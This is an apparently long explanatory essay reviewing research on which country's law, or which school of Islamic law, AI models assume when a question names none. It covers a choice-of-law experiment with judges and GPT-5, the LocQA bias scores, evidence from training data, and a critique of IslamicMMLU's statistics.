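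GPT-5 might also have relied on outside knowledge, because the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019, after the judges took part. When Posner and Saran supplied the papers and asked whether Kansas had a cap, the model answered that it did. That answer is right within the experiment but would mislead someone with a real claim in Kansas today.

### The judges and the cap

The judges' departures mostly favoured the larger award. Kansas law was the designated law for 28 of the 61 judges (46%), but only 19 of the 61 (31%) applied the cap. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought it unjust to cut a badly injured person's compensation by two-thirds. This *cap aversion* differs from sympathy for a likeable party, since a judge can also think that an unlikeable plaintiff deserves full compensation. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps on non-economic damages. *Bias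 in Choice of Law* (Klerman, 2023) also found some bias towards plaintiffs in a database of real vehicle accidents.

Habit is a rival explanation. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) posted on the blog Conflict of Laws, Klerman and Spamann reported that judges who were supposed to use the South Dakota standard tended to apply the law of the place of the accident. Only a narrow majority did so, 26 of 48. When the crash happened in Nebraska, 17 of 23 judges chose the law of the place, but when it happened in Kansas, only 9 of 25 did. Habit alone doesn't explain that large difference, and cap aversion fits it better.

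It is harder to say whether the Wyoming rule restrained the judges more than the South Dakota standard. The share of judges applying the cap fell short of the designated share by 17 percentage points in South Dakota and by 8 in Wyoming, which is consistent with a standard leaving more room to avoid an unwelcome result. But only 13 judges received a Wyoming version, so the 8-point gap represents a single judge. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that rules constrain judges more than standards, or that the law affected the decisions at all. Posner and Saran likewise offer cap aversion as a plausible explanation that the data cannot confirm.

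### Older models

Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's score of 100%, and the other models scored lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, OpenAI's GPT-4o 90%, o4-mini 79%, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 75%. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 each scored 50%, slightly below the judges.

GPT-4.1 chose the law of the shared home in every run. It therefore gave the designated answer in all the South Dakota runs and in none of the Wyoming runs, which made up half the total, even though those runs gave it Wyoming's rule. This is the most useful result in the robustness checks for studying defaults, because it shows that a model can keep applying its preferred rule when explicitly given a different one. Posner and Saran similarly suggest that the model treats the shared home as correct whatever the governing doctrine.

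All 21 of GPT-4o's wrong decisions were in South Dakota versions with the crash in Nebraska. Twelve stated that Parker and Rodgers lived in different states, although the doctrine depends on where they lived when they crashed. Seven included Nebraska's lack of a cap among the reasons. None of the 17 judges who made the same choice mentioned the cap in writing.

Posner and Saran distinguish *reasoning models*, which work through intermediate steps before answering, from other models. The distinction is not clear-cut, and they classified Llama 4 Scout differently in an earlier study. It also does not fully predict the scores, since GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored higher than two models that they classify as reasoning models. Release date does not fully predict the scores either. The two newest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored highest, but GPT-4o scored higher than o4-mini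 and GPT-4.1, which are both newer.

### Error or discretion?

The 52% figure counts every departure from the designated answer as a mistake, which is open to dispute in South Dakota. The *Restatement* comment that the state's courts adopted says only that the shared home is "likely" to have the most significant relationship to the question of damages. One judge noted that the car rental, the crash and the medical treatment had all been in Kansas, and called the shared home in Nebraska trivial by comparison. Posner and Saran think the standard may permit that judge's decision.

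The designated answer also has support. Reppy observes in the *Indiana Law Journal* that many courts using the second *Restatement* apply the law of the parties' shared home when the issue is who bears a loss rather than how people should behave. A cap on damages concerns who bears a loss. On this view, the standard works almost like a rule, which is how Klerman and Spamann treated it.

The judges' written reasons help separate the two possibilities. Of the 26 who departed from the designated answer in South Dakota, 14 relied on the fact that the parties lived in different states, which was true only after Rodgers moved. They used the wrong date, which is a mistake even under a flexible standard. In Wyoming, three judges departed, and two invoked the public policy exception to avoid the Kansas cap. The exception is a recognised ground, though a doubtful one here, since in *Loucks* Cardozo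 refused to apply it merely because another state measured damages differently.

If we count those two judges as correct, along with the 12 in South Dakota who did not get the date wrong, the judges' score rises from 52% to 75%. Discretion could therefore account for about half of the gap between them and GPT-5. The rest looks like ordinary error by judges working under time pressure, without the clerks and colleagues they would normally consult. GPT-5 avoided the mistake that most of them made, and in one South Dakota opinion it noted that Rodgers's later move did not change the analysis.

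Klerman and Spamann recognised another weakness in the design, which is that the two states' doctrines differ in both form and content. Wyoming has a rule that points to the place of the accident, while South Dakota has a standard that points to the shared home. If judges comply more in Wyoming, they may find rules more binding, or they may simply think that the law of the place of the accident should govern. GPT-4.1's scores are similarly ambiguous, though they are far more likely to reflect a preference for the law of the shared home than a tendency to obey standards and ignore rules. Separating form from content would take a third forum, with a fixed rule that the law of the shared home governs. The confound matters less for GPT-5, which followed both doctrines every time.

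### Naming an approach does not always change the answer

Legal theorists have long disagreed about whether judges should always follow the letter of the law. *Formalists* hold that judges should apply legal rules and precedents whatever they think of the result. *Legal realists* hold that judges also respond to morality and policy, and some realists think they should.

The dispute was central to an earlier experiment in *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026). The experiment reused a case from *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), in which 31 federal judges considered an appeal by a military commander convicted of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. Some judges received a precedent that supported the conviction, and others received one against it. The commander was either remorseful or openly contemptuous of the court. The defendant's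 character affected the judges' decisions, but the precedent had no detectable effect. In 100 runs, GPT-4o followed the precedent regardless of the defendant's character, much as law students had done in a repeat of the experiment. Posner and Saran doubt that this makes GPT-4o a better judge, since by the same reasoning students would be better judges than professionals.

They then tried to make GPT-4o decide less formally, with little success. They gave it Lon Fuller's *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers* (1949), in which five fictional judges with different philosophies disagree about a killing, and asked how each judge would decide the remorseful commander's appeal when precedent supported the conviction. GPT-4o predicted that two would uphold the conviction, two would reverse it and one would abstain. But when they told the model to decide the appeal itself under each of the five philosophies,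 it upheld the conviction every time. When told to decide as a realist, it cited policy to support the result that precedent already favoured.

A realist could sincerely uphold that conviction, so none of these verdicts is plainly wrong. But the model predicted that the philosophies would disagree and then reached the same verdict under all of them. An answer can use the vocabulary of the framework named in the prompt without the framework influencing the result. To test whether a model is using a framework, researchers therefore need cases in which different frameworks give different answers, as Wyoming and South Dakota law do in the crash case.

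### The choice was already on the table

GPT-5's system prompt told it to decide "whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies", which identified the choice and limited it to two options. The papers set out the forum's doctrine, and a memorandum argued for each side. GPT-5 still had to apply the right doctrine, date the parties' domicile correctly and reject the weaker argument. Many judges failed to do this, so the task did test legal skill, but that skill is useful only after somebody has noticed that more than one law could apply.

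Suppose Parker instead typed: "My friend crashed the car and I have permanent scars. How much can I get for pain and suffering?" GPT-5 could ask where the crash happened, explain that the answer differs by state, or give her one state's figure as if it applied everywhere. We can't tell from its 200 correct decisions which it would do. Similarly, nobody asked the lawyers for the two tourists in Manchester to argue the choice between English and Portuguese law, though they might have done it very well if a judge had asked.

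The experiment also could not test whether the judges or the model favored the law of the forum, because the courts were in Wyoming and South Dakota and the choice was between Kansas and Nebraska law. Both options were American, so it could not show whether a model prefers American law to another country's. The prompt forced a choice between two named answers, so it could not test whether a model would disclose which law it had assumed.

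The result helps in interpreting later failures. If GPT-5 gave Parker the wrong state's figure after a question that named no state, the likelier explanation would be that it had never treated her question as requiring a choice, because the result rules out a general inability to apply choice-of-law rules. GPT-4.1 ignored Wyoming's rule even when the rule was in the prompt, so either explanation could account for the same error.

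## Which country's rules do models assume when none is named?

In the crash case, GPT-5 had to choose between two laws named in its instructions. Wang and Suresh named no country in their prompts. They counted how often models compared several countries, kept to general principles, or committed to one country, and they recorded which country that was.

### Sixty prompts in English and Chinese

The researchers took 60 topics from collections of legal-help questions and from documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They rewrote each topic as a short noun phrase, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage" or "Minimum wage setting mechanisms", that named no country, statute or agency. A bilingual researcher wrote matching English and Chinese versions. Four of the models came from American developers (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three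 from Chinese ones (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B). Each model answered every prompt in both languages under the three system-prompt conditions.

The annotator gave every answer one of six labels without knowing which model had written it. *US*, *China* and *Other* are for answers based on a single jurisdiction. *Multiple* is for answers that name two or more jurisdictions without committing to one, and *Generic* is for answers from which no jurisdiction can be inferred. *None* is for refusals and off-topic replies, which were rare. For example, an answer about income tax is *Multiple* if it lists American and Chinese tax brackets side by side, and *Generic* if it explains that most countries tax higher incomes at higher rates.

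The table pools the seven models. Each row covers 420 answers, and the figures are percentages.

| System prompt | Language | US | China | Other | Multiple | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | English | 23.6 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 46.2 | 25.5 |
| None added | Chinese | 1.0 | 51.0 | 0.2 | 12.4 | 35.5 |
| Direct and concise | English | 25.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 28.1 | 45.2 |
| Direct and concise | Chinese | 1.4 | 45.2 | 0.2 | 9.5 | 43.6 |
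| Single best response | English | 74.5 | 0.7 | 16.0 | 0.5 | 8.3 |
| Single best response | Chinese | 2.4 | 53.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 42.9 |

With no added prompt, 72% of the English answers compared countries or stayed generic, and 24% used American rules alone. The Chinese answers used a single country's rules more often, nearly always China's. Demanding a single best response tripled the share of English answers that used American rules, to 74.5%. It hardly changed the Chinese answers, of which 53.3% used China's rules and 43% remained generic.

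Those two percentages, the study's headline figures, show a stronger default for English prompts, but only when models were forced to choose. When they weren't, a Chinese prompt was about twice as likely to get Chinese rules as an English prompt was to get American ones.

The forced choice also led models to pick a third jurisdiction, such as Britain or the European Union, in 16% of the English answers. The topics probably explain some of this. For example, the United States has no value-added tax, so a model that must describe one value-added tax system has to choose a foreign one.

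### The language gap

To measure the effect of the prompt's language, Wang and Suresh subtract one share from another:

US gap = p(US | English) − p(US | Chinese)

China gap = p(China | Chinese) − p(China | English)

The term p(US | English) is the share of answers to English prompts that use American rules, and the other terms are defined the same way. Wang and Suresh calculated both gaps under each system prompt, separately for the American and the Chinese developers' models. For the Chinese developers' models with no added prompt, the US gap is 16.1 − 1.1 = 15.0 percentage points, and the China gap is 61.7 − 7.8 = 53.9 points.

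All twelve gaps are positive, ranging from 15.0 to 75.6 points. Their sizes are imprecise because each group contains only three or four models. For example, the American developers' models have a China gap of 42.5 points with no added prompt, with a 95% interval from 17 to 65. The direction is much more certain, since all seven models showed it under all three system prompts.

The language of the prompt affected which country's rules a model used far more than the developer's country did. When an English prompt required a single answer, models from Chinese developers used American rules 81% of the time, more often than models from American developers did (70%). Across all three conditions, Qwen3-8B never answered an English prompt with Chinese rules, and neither GPT-5.4 nor Claude Haiku 4.5 ever answered a Chinese prompt with American ones. Individual models also differed in how readily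 they adopted one country's rules, with GPT-5.4 using American rules in 25% of its English answers and Gemini 3 Flash in 54%.

### How much the labels and prompts can bear

A second person rechecked 150 of the answers and agreed with the first labeller on 125 (83%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.78. Disagreement on about one label in six is too little to create gaps of 50 or 70 points, but it could shift the balance between the *Multiple* and *Generic* columns. The *Generic* column could also include some silent defaults, because a labeller may not recognise one country's overtime rate when an answer presents it as a general principle and names no institution.

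The wording of the prompts is a larger concern. "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" reads like the title of an encyclopedia article, and a model may reasonably respond with an overview of several countries. Someone who types "I lost my job on Friday, can I get any money?" wants to know how much they can get and which form to fill in, and may get a less cautious answer. Wang and Suresh describe the prompts as diagnostic probes, not a sample of real questions, so the 72% rate of cautious answers in English may not carry over to ordinary use.

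The Chinese prompts also contain hints about the country. They are in simplified characters, the standard script in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. One of them uses *xingzheng fuyi*, "administrative reconsideration", a statutory procedure in mainland China for challenging official decisions. These features are evidence for answering with mainland law, and that guess will be right for most people who write this way. But it will be wrong for a nurse in Toronto who asks about Canadian unemployment insurance in Chinese because she finds it easiest. Wang and Suresh are most concerned with immigrants and international students.

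For similar reasons, they make no causal claim. The prompts in the two languages also differ in wording, and a company that sells access to a model may add hidden instructions about the user's region. They measured the difference a user would see.

### A score for American answers

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) introduces LocQA, a test of whether models assume American rules even when asked in languages such as Korean or Spanish. It has 44 questions in 12 languages, including "What is the legal drinking age?", "When does the fiscal year start?" and "What is the national emergency phone number?" Bilingual annotators translated the questions and looked up the answers for 49 *locales*, each a pairing of a language with a country where at least a million people speak it natively. Spanish has 20 locales, including the United States, while Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and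 Japanese have one each. Some questions, such as the one about the first letter of the alphabet, don't concern norms, so LocQA measures geographic defaults in general rather than only defaults about rules.

Thirty-two models answered with no instructions and no list of options. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged which of the known answers each response had offered as correct. Its judgments matched those of human checkers in 92% of a sample of 80.

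The US-bias score is a difference between two frequencies:

B_US = P_obs − P_exp

P_obs is the share of questions on which the response contains the American answer. P_exp is the share expected by coincidence, because other countries' answers sometimes match the American one. For each question, P_exp is the fraction of the language's locales whose correct answer matches the American answer. Mor-Lan and colleagues average the score over the questions in each language, then over the 11 non-English languages.

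For example, the question "What is my international telephone country code?" has seven locales in French: Belgium (+32), Canada (+1), the Democratic Republic of the Congo (+243), France (+33), Haiti (+509), Mali (+223) and Switzerland (+41). Of these, only Canada shares the American code, +1, so the expected value is 1/7, or 0.14. A response that contains +1 has an observed value of 1 and scores 0.86. A response that gives only +33 scores −0.14.

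Across all the models, the American answer appeared in 50% of responses, compared with an expected 26%, for an average score of 0.24. Falcon 3 scored about 0, and Grok 4 scored highest, at 0.42. Developers have since replaced the strongest models in both this study and Wang and Suresh's, so these rates may not describe current models.

Mor-Lan and colleagues also sorted the American answers by type:

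| Type | What the response does | Example | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Adds the American answer to a correct local one | Korean speaker gets the codes for Korea, the US and Japan | 17.5% |
| Selection | Picks the local option that matches the American one | Spanish speaker gets "911", right in Mexico but not in Spain | 8.7% |
| Erasure | Replaces the local answer with the American one | French speaker gets 1787 as the date of "the constitution" | 6.5% |
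| Framing | Explains the local answer by contrast with the US | Spanish speaker gets Spanish verb forms compared with English | 1.4% |

A fifth type covers coincidence, as when a model gives 21 as the drinking age in Indonesian and Indonesia's own limit is also 21.

### When an open list counts as bias

The Korean response in the table began "It depends on your location" and listed codes for Korea, for the United States and Canada, and for Japan. Wang and Suresh would have labelled it *Multiple*, and it would probably pass the American-framing check in *WildSEEK*. But LocQA counts it as containing the American answer, just as it would count a bare "+1".

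The effect on the score can be large. A model with no preference for the United States could answer the French telephone question by listing some of the seven French-speaking locales at random. If it lists *k* of them, the chance that Canada's +1 appears is *k*/7, and its expected score is (*k* − 1)/7. That score is 0 for one locale and 0.29 for three, which is above the average for the 32 real models. Listing all seven is a complete and correct answer that never mentions the United States, yet it scores 0.86, the maximum for this item.

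This objection is weaker for the four languages with a single locale. A Japanese speaker's question has one local answer, so the American answer can appear only by coincidence or because the model introduced it. Mor-Lan and colleagues can also fairly ask why models use the United States so often to illustrate variety. But the Korean response used Japan as an example too. To show that the United States is special, we would need the same score for other foreign countries, such as Japan or Britain.

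By contrast, the score penalizes responses that give no concrete answer. The judge found no known answer in 18% of responses, which included refusals and hedged replies that named no value. Models that gave concrete answers more often scored higher (r = 0.80, where 1 is a perfect correlation), but the ranking of the models changed little when Mor-Lan and colleagues excluded responses without one. The penalty is still a problem for measuring disclosure, because a model lowers its score by asking "which country are you in?" but raises it by openly listing the options. A model that silently assumes France whenever someone writes in French would score well on the telephone question, even though it would give users in Mali the wrong code.

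Intrusion, the type most likely to include open comparisons, is more common than erasure and selection combined. Erasure and selection are closer to a silent American default and together make up 15.2% of responses. That figure is only a rough measure of the silent default, because "911" is also the correct emergency number for a Mexican user and some intrusions may give the American answer without explanation.

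The low score for law questions is weak evidence that models are safe on legal matters. These questions averaged 0.05, against 0.30 for questions about the state and country, but there are only three of them, on jaywalking, pepper spray and paid holiday. Local answers match the American one 54% of the time, so the score could not have gone above 0.46. Many other legal rules, including the drinking age, parental leave and the minimum driving age, are in the state-and-country category, where the score was high.

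### Large countries and small ones

A model answering a French speaker in Mali is more likely to assume French rules than American ones. Mor-Lan and colleagues measured this with a *regional bias* score for each locale. The score is the locale's share of all matches in a model's responses divided by its share of the matches in the answer key. A score above 1 means the locale's answers appear more often than they would if the model treated all locales evenly, and a score below 1 means they appear less often.

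In Spanish, models gave the answers for Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States too often, and those for Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador too rarely. In English, they overrepresented the United States and underrepresented South Africa, New Zealand and Australia. In French, they overrepresented France and underrepresented Haiti, Mali and the Congo.

Locales with more speakers tended to score higher (r = 0.64). The relationship is roughly logarithmic, with a locale scoring about 0.19 higher when it has ten times as many speakers. Population accounts for 41% of the variation under this fit. The Congo has more French speakers than Belgium or Switzerland, yet its answers appeared too rarely. How much a country publishes online may also matter.

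Favouring populous countries makes sense if the aim is to guess the user's country correctly as often as possible. An even score of 1 for every locale would require models to give Honduran answers as readily as Mexican ones, and a model that knows only that a user speaks Spanish would then be wrong more often. However, the same people get the wrong answers every time, and a Honduran user who receives "911" or a Mexican retirement age with no country attached has no way of knowing that the model was guessing.

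### American text in the training data

The American default probably comes from the text that models learn from. Wang and Suresh suggest that English phrases such as "income tax" and "labor union" often occur near the names of American agencies and statutes, while their Chinese equivalents occur near mainland institutions. A model trained on such text would then supply American institutions in English and Chinese ones in Chinese. This would also explain why Chinese developers' models apply American rules in English, if they learned English from much the same web pages as other models.

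Evidence about training data is easier to find for spelling than for law. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, counted uses of 1,813 matched pairs of American and British forms in six collections of text used for *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training. American forms were more common in all six. In C4, a widely used collection of web pages, they made up 75% of spellings and 67% of vocabulary choices.

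The skew continued in 21 public datasets used for later stages of training, where 76% of nearly 29 million occurrences were American. The share reached 81% in the data used to train models on which responses people prefer or consider safe. Nayeem and Rafiei then tested models on pairs of sentences that differed only in the regional form. All ten model versions assigned a lower probability to the British sentence. The difference was larger after the later training stages in all five model families, although Nayeem and Rafiei say that only a controlled experiment could show that those stages caused the increase.

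Spelling doesn't reliably show which country's law a page describes. Nigerian and Indian writers mostly use British spelling, so a page containing "labour" could describe the employment law of any of a dozen countries. A direct count of pages by country would be better evidence. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to assign a region to each of 30.9 billion web documents using only its web address, and succeeded for 26% of them.

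The largest group that Al Ghussin and colleagues could label was British English, with 1.33 billion documents. This is unlikely to mean that Britain publishes more than the United States, because British sites often end in .uk, while American sites tend to end in .com, which identifies no country. The researchers treat the labels as weak evidence, since a site's address doesn't show where its author or readers live. It is plausible that English text about public institutions is mostly American, but these labels can't confirm it.

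### What tuning adds

Mor-Lan and colleagues examined instruction tuning more directly by testing models from before and after it. The models had 4 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They preceded each LocQA question with three solved questions whose answers are the same everywhere, such as "What is 2+2?", so that the untuned models would give a short answer.

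In every model family, the tuned version had a higher US-bias score than the untuned one, while bias among countries that share a language (regional bias) generally fell. Mor-Lan and colleagues attribute both changes to the number of answers models list. Untuned models tend to give one local answer, while tuned models give several, which is meant to be more helpful. Longer lists spread the answers across more of the countries that share a language, but they also bring in the United States. The increase in valid answers per question correlated almost perfectly with the rise in US bias (r = 0.95), but its correlation with the fall in regional bias was weaker and not statistically significant (r = 0.47).

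Part of that near-perfect correlation arises because adding an answer to a list can raise the US-bias score or leave it unchanged, but never lower it, as the French telephone codes illustrate. The comparison is therefore good evidence that tuning makes models list more options, often including American answers, but weak evidence that tuned models more often assume American rules. Comparing only the responses that give a single answer could test whether they do.

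Two other experiments varied the training, so they provide better evidence about causes. In *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) started with an untuned version of Google's Gemma 12B and applied four methods that developers use to make a model's knowledge equally available in all its languages. The simplest was to train the model on 6,000 English instructions and responses machine-translated into Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic.

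Han and colleagues then gave the model two multiple-choice tests. One covered academic subjects, where the right answer is the same everywhere. The other covered everyday local knowledge, but they had deleted the country's name from the questions, so the model had to infer the country from the language. All four methods raised the average academic score, by 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points, and lowered the local score, by up to 3.4 points. Training on translated instructions lowered the local score the least.

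These are small changes in one model, and the questions were about daily life rather than law. But they show that training can weaken a local default as a side effect of a useful improvement. Training a model to give the same answer to "What percentage of the body is water?" in Korean and English may also push it towards a single answer to "What is the emergency number?"

Training on human preferences could also produce a default by exaggerating a small majority. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) starts from the standard formula for this kind of training. The formula multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(β*r*), where *r* is the response's reward and β sets how far training may move the model from its starting point. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer with American or British rules, and raters' slight preference gives the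 American answer a reward 0.1 higher. With β at 10, the American answer's probability rises from 50% to 73%. With the same preference and β at 50, it rises to over 99%.

Dierking and colleagues tested the effect with questions about cultural values, such as whether to put the individual or the group first. They trained three models towards one side of each disagreement. With ordinary supervised training, the models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, which the training had left out. The training was deliberately one-sided, so the study shows how a default can form but not how any commercial model got its own.

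Tuning does not push every model in the same direction. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared models before and after tuning on conflicts between a culture's norms and a person's preferences. Llama and Qwen became more willing to side with the person, while DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards the culture's norms. In LocQA, American answers rose more uniformly across model families, perhaps because longer lists explain so much of the rise.

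### Knowing the local answer without using it

A model that answers "911" to a Spanish speaker may still have learned that Spain uses 112. Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers in various languages with and without the cultural context in the prompt. The models gave local answers more often with the context, a difference the researchers call the *explicit-implicit localization gap*. Only the prompt had changed, so the models must already have had much of the knowledge.

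They also brought out this local knowledge without naming the place. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, and adding a suitable fixed list to these can shift the model's answers. One such addition moved answers towards the local culture in every non-English language they tried. Han and colleagues used a similar technique to recover some of the local answers that their training had suppressed, which suggests that the training had hidden the knowledge more than it had destroyed it.

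Naming the country is the easier remedy for a user, but it has limits. Veselovsky and colleagues found that explicit context made answers less varied and more stereotyped. *DiSCo* (2026) tested six tuned models on everyday customs in 12 countries. The models mostly chose British or American answers when the prompt mentioned no place, and they followed a location cue only 43% to 57% of the time when given one.

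Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated their questions with the locale stated, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" American answers made up a larger share of the mistakes in more accurate models. Among models that were right more than 70% of the time, the correlation between accuracy and that share was 0.64. A weak model may fail because it doesn't know the local answer and guesses at random. As models learn more local facts, a larger share of their remaining errors comes from giving the American answer even though the prompt names another country.

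Heavy one-sided training can make this worse. As Dierking and colleagues trained their models further, explicit instructions to answer from the opposite point of view worked less and less well. In most of the failures, the models could no longer identify which of two answers matched the view in the prompt. Training them on that recognition task alone restored much of the lost ability and left the default mostly unchanged. The default and the ability to depart from it are therefore partly separate, so a developer could repair that ability without first agreeing on what the default should be.

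## Which school of Islamic law do models follow when none is named?

Sunni Islam has four main schools of law: the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali. They draw on the same scripture and accept one another as valid, but often rule differently on the same act. Because a question can have several right answers, Islamic law allows a cleaner test of a model's defaults than emergency numbers do, since a model that tells someone in Madrid to call 911 has made a mistake.

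For example, the four schools disagree about whether a man must pray the five daily prayers in congregation, and a model could give any of their answers and be right. Hanbali jurists say that every man must. Shafi'i jurists treat it as a communal obligation, which lapses for everyone else once enough people in a place have met it. Maliki jurists recommend it, and Hanafi jurists usually rank it just below a strict duty.

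The missing fact is often the asker's school. A Moroccan probably follows the Maliki school and a Turk the Hanafi, and where a state enforces Islamic family law, the school can also affect a court case. But a recent convert may not have chosen a school, in which case no further detail would determine which one applies. The language of the question is weak evidence, because people write Standard Arabic from Morocco to Oman. It indicates a school much less clearly than simplified Chinese indicates a country.

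### Eight hundred questions with four right answers

*IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,013 multiple-choice questions in Arabic about the Quran, the sayings of the Prophet and Islamic law. In 800 of the law questions, each of the four options is the ruling of a different, unnamed school. The researchers gave the test to 26 models, counted how often each model chose each school's ruling, and compared the results with an even split of 25% per school. They shuffled the options, so a model that always answered "A" would also choose each school about 25% of the time.

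OpenAI's models extracted the rulings from Abd al-Rahman al-Jaziri's 20th-century encyclopedia of the four schools, and GPT-5.1 drafted the questions. A professor at Al-Azhar University in Cairo checked 213 of the law questions and approved 207.

The prompt required models to select "the correct answer" and reply with a single letter. This implied that only one answer was correct and left models no room to disclose which school they had assumed or to object that other answers could also be correct. By contrast, the guide for assistants in *JaleesBench* (2026), Kadous and Olsen's test of spiritual advice to Muslims, prohibits definitive rulings where scholars genuinely disagree. It requires an assistant to acknowledge the disagreement and refer the person to a qualified scholar.

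Some of the questions also have fewer distinct answers than options. In the example that Abdelaal and colleagues print, a previously married woman wants to marry without a guardian. Under the Hanafi option, the marriage is valid and the guardian may only object. Under the other three, it is invalid or void, with slightly different wording. A model that treats the marriage as invalid must therefore choose among three schools by their phrasing. A model that picked "valid" and "invalid" equally often on questions like this one would choose the Hanafi option half the time without favouring the Hanafi school as such.

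### The reported figures conflict

Gemini 3 Flash chose among the four schools almost evenly. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling 35.6% of the time. Models built for Arabic, including Qatar's Fanar, Saudi Arabia's ALLaM and the UAE's Jais, leaned towards the Hanafi school, choosing it 32% to 33% of the time.

To judge whether such leanings could be chance, Abdelaal and colleagues used a chi-squared test:

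χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

O is the number of times a model chose a school, E is the number expected if it chose all four equally often, and the sum runs over the four schools. With 800 questions, E is 200. Testing 26 models makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance, so the researchers divided the usual significance level of 0.05 by 26, which raises the χ² threshold to about 14.9. They report that only Claude Opus 4.5 passed it, with 16.06.

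GPT-5.1 should have exceeded the χ² threshold easily. Its share of 35.6% is about 285 of 800 answers, or 85 more than the expected 200, which contributes 85²/200 ≈ 36 to χ². The remaining 515 answers contribute least if the other three schools split them equally, at about 172 each, which adds another 12. GPT-5.1's χ² is therefore at least 48, more than three times the threshold. The same calculation gives a χ² of at least 21 for the Arabic models.

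The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 is also odd, because it does not fit with the other reported results. A χ² of 16.06 on 800 answers means that no school received more than 31.1% of the model's choices. The one model reported as significantly biased would then favor any one school less strongly than several models reported as passing the test.

A smaller sample would reconcile them, and scores in the paper's appendix suggest that the researchers used one. The appendix gives each model's score on questions comparing the schools, of which there are supposedly 780. For 25 of the 26 models, that score is a multiple of 1/35, such as 54.3%, 77.1% or 80.0%, which suggests that the column covers only 35 questions. The scores for the individual schools show similar patterns. Together they point to about 795 scored questions on law, a quarter of the 3,200 that the paper describes. If the researchers also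 used a quarter of the preference questions, each model answered about 200 of those.

| | Reported | If 800 answers | If 200 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 35.6% Hanbali | χ² at least 48 | χ² at least 12 |
| Arabic-specialised models | 32–33% Hanafi | χ² at least 21–27 | χ² at least 5–7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | χ² = 16.06 | largest share at most 31.1% | largest share at most 37.3% |

With 200 answers, all the reported results are compatible with a threshold of 14.9, though this is a reconstruction that only the raw counts could confirm. With 800 answers, GPT-5.1's preference for Hanbali rulings is far too large to be chance, but with 200, at least one of 26 unbiased models would reach a χ² of 12 in about one study out of six. GPT-5.1 also drafted the questions, so even a real preference might partly reflect how it worded the options.

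### What an even split hides

More accurate models tended to choose more evenly. The correlation between accuracy and the size of the bias was −0.38, borderline significant (p = 0.049). The rank correlation was stronger, at −0.53 (p = 0.005). Abdelaal and colleagues suggest that better reasoning may reduce the skew, though they note that some accurate models were still skewed.

A model can have defaults on particular topics even if it chooses each school equally often overall. For example, it could choose the Hanafi ruling on every question about marriage and the Maliki ruling on every question about fasting. Each answer would still follow one school. A Maliki user who relied on a perfectly even model would get the Maliki option about a quarter of the time.

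That user may also care about consistency. Rabbani, in *Can I Rely on ChatGPT for Islamic Guidance?*, calls a school "a reliable, complete path of practice", and a model that drew evenly on four schools would not follow any such path. Rabbani is a scholar who answers questions for the website SeekersGuidance, whose question form lets people choose a school, whereas the test doesn't specify one. An even split may therefore not be the right baseline.

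Developers have already replaced many of the models in the study, which ran between December 2025 and March 2026. *IslamicMMLU Leaderboard* (Magdy, 2026) announced a public ranking that reports each model's school preference and accepts new models, so researchers can repeat the test.

### Where a Hanafi lean could come from

Abdelaal and colleagues suggest that the Arabic models may have learned from texts from the Gulf, where the paper says Hanafi law predominates. But the Hanbali school is the main one in Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The Maliki school has long been strong in Kuwait, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, and many Omanis are Ibadi, a branch of Islam outside the four schools. If Gulf texts had set the default, we would expect the models to lean Hanbali or Maliki.

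Hanafi law predominates in Turkey, Central Asia and much of South Asia. It was also the official school of the Ottoman Empire and still influences family law in Arab countries such as Egypt. Arabic texts from outside the Gulf are therefore a more plausible source of the lean, if it is real.

*Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation, that more Hanafi material is available online. Its test uses 120 questions, mostly about worship, from a Kuwaiti encyclopedia of Islamic law. Each question has a reference answer for all four schools in both Arabic and English, which makes 960 question-answer pairs. The models wrote their own answers instead of picking from multiple choices. The table shows the percentage of answers that the judge, GPT-4o, marked fully correct for the three best models.

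| Model | Language | Hanafi | Maliki | Shafi'i | Hanbali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | English | 56 | 37 | 41 | 49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | English | 50 | 34 | 36 | 42 |
| Fanar | English | 35 | 35 | 42 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | Arabic | 30 | 26 | 29 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Arabic | 31 | 17 | 28 | 26 |
| Fanar | Arabic | 31 | 23 | 28 | 29 |

Atif and colleagues' figures show a Hanafi advantage for Gemini in English that is almost as large as GPT-4o's, although they describe the advantage as particular to GPT-4o. In Arabic, the Hanafi score is the highest for all three models, though mostly by a small margin. This fits the idea that models have seen more Hanafi text.

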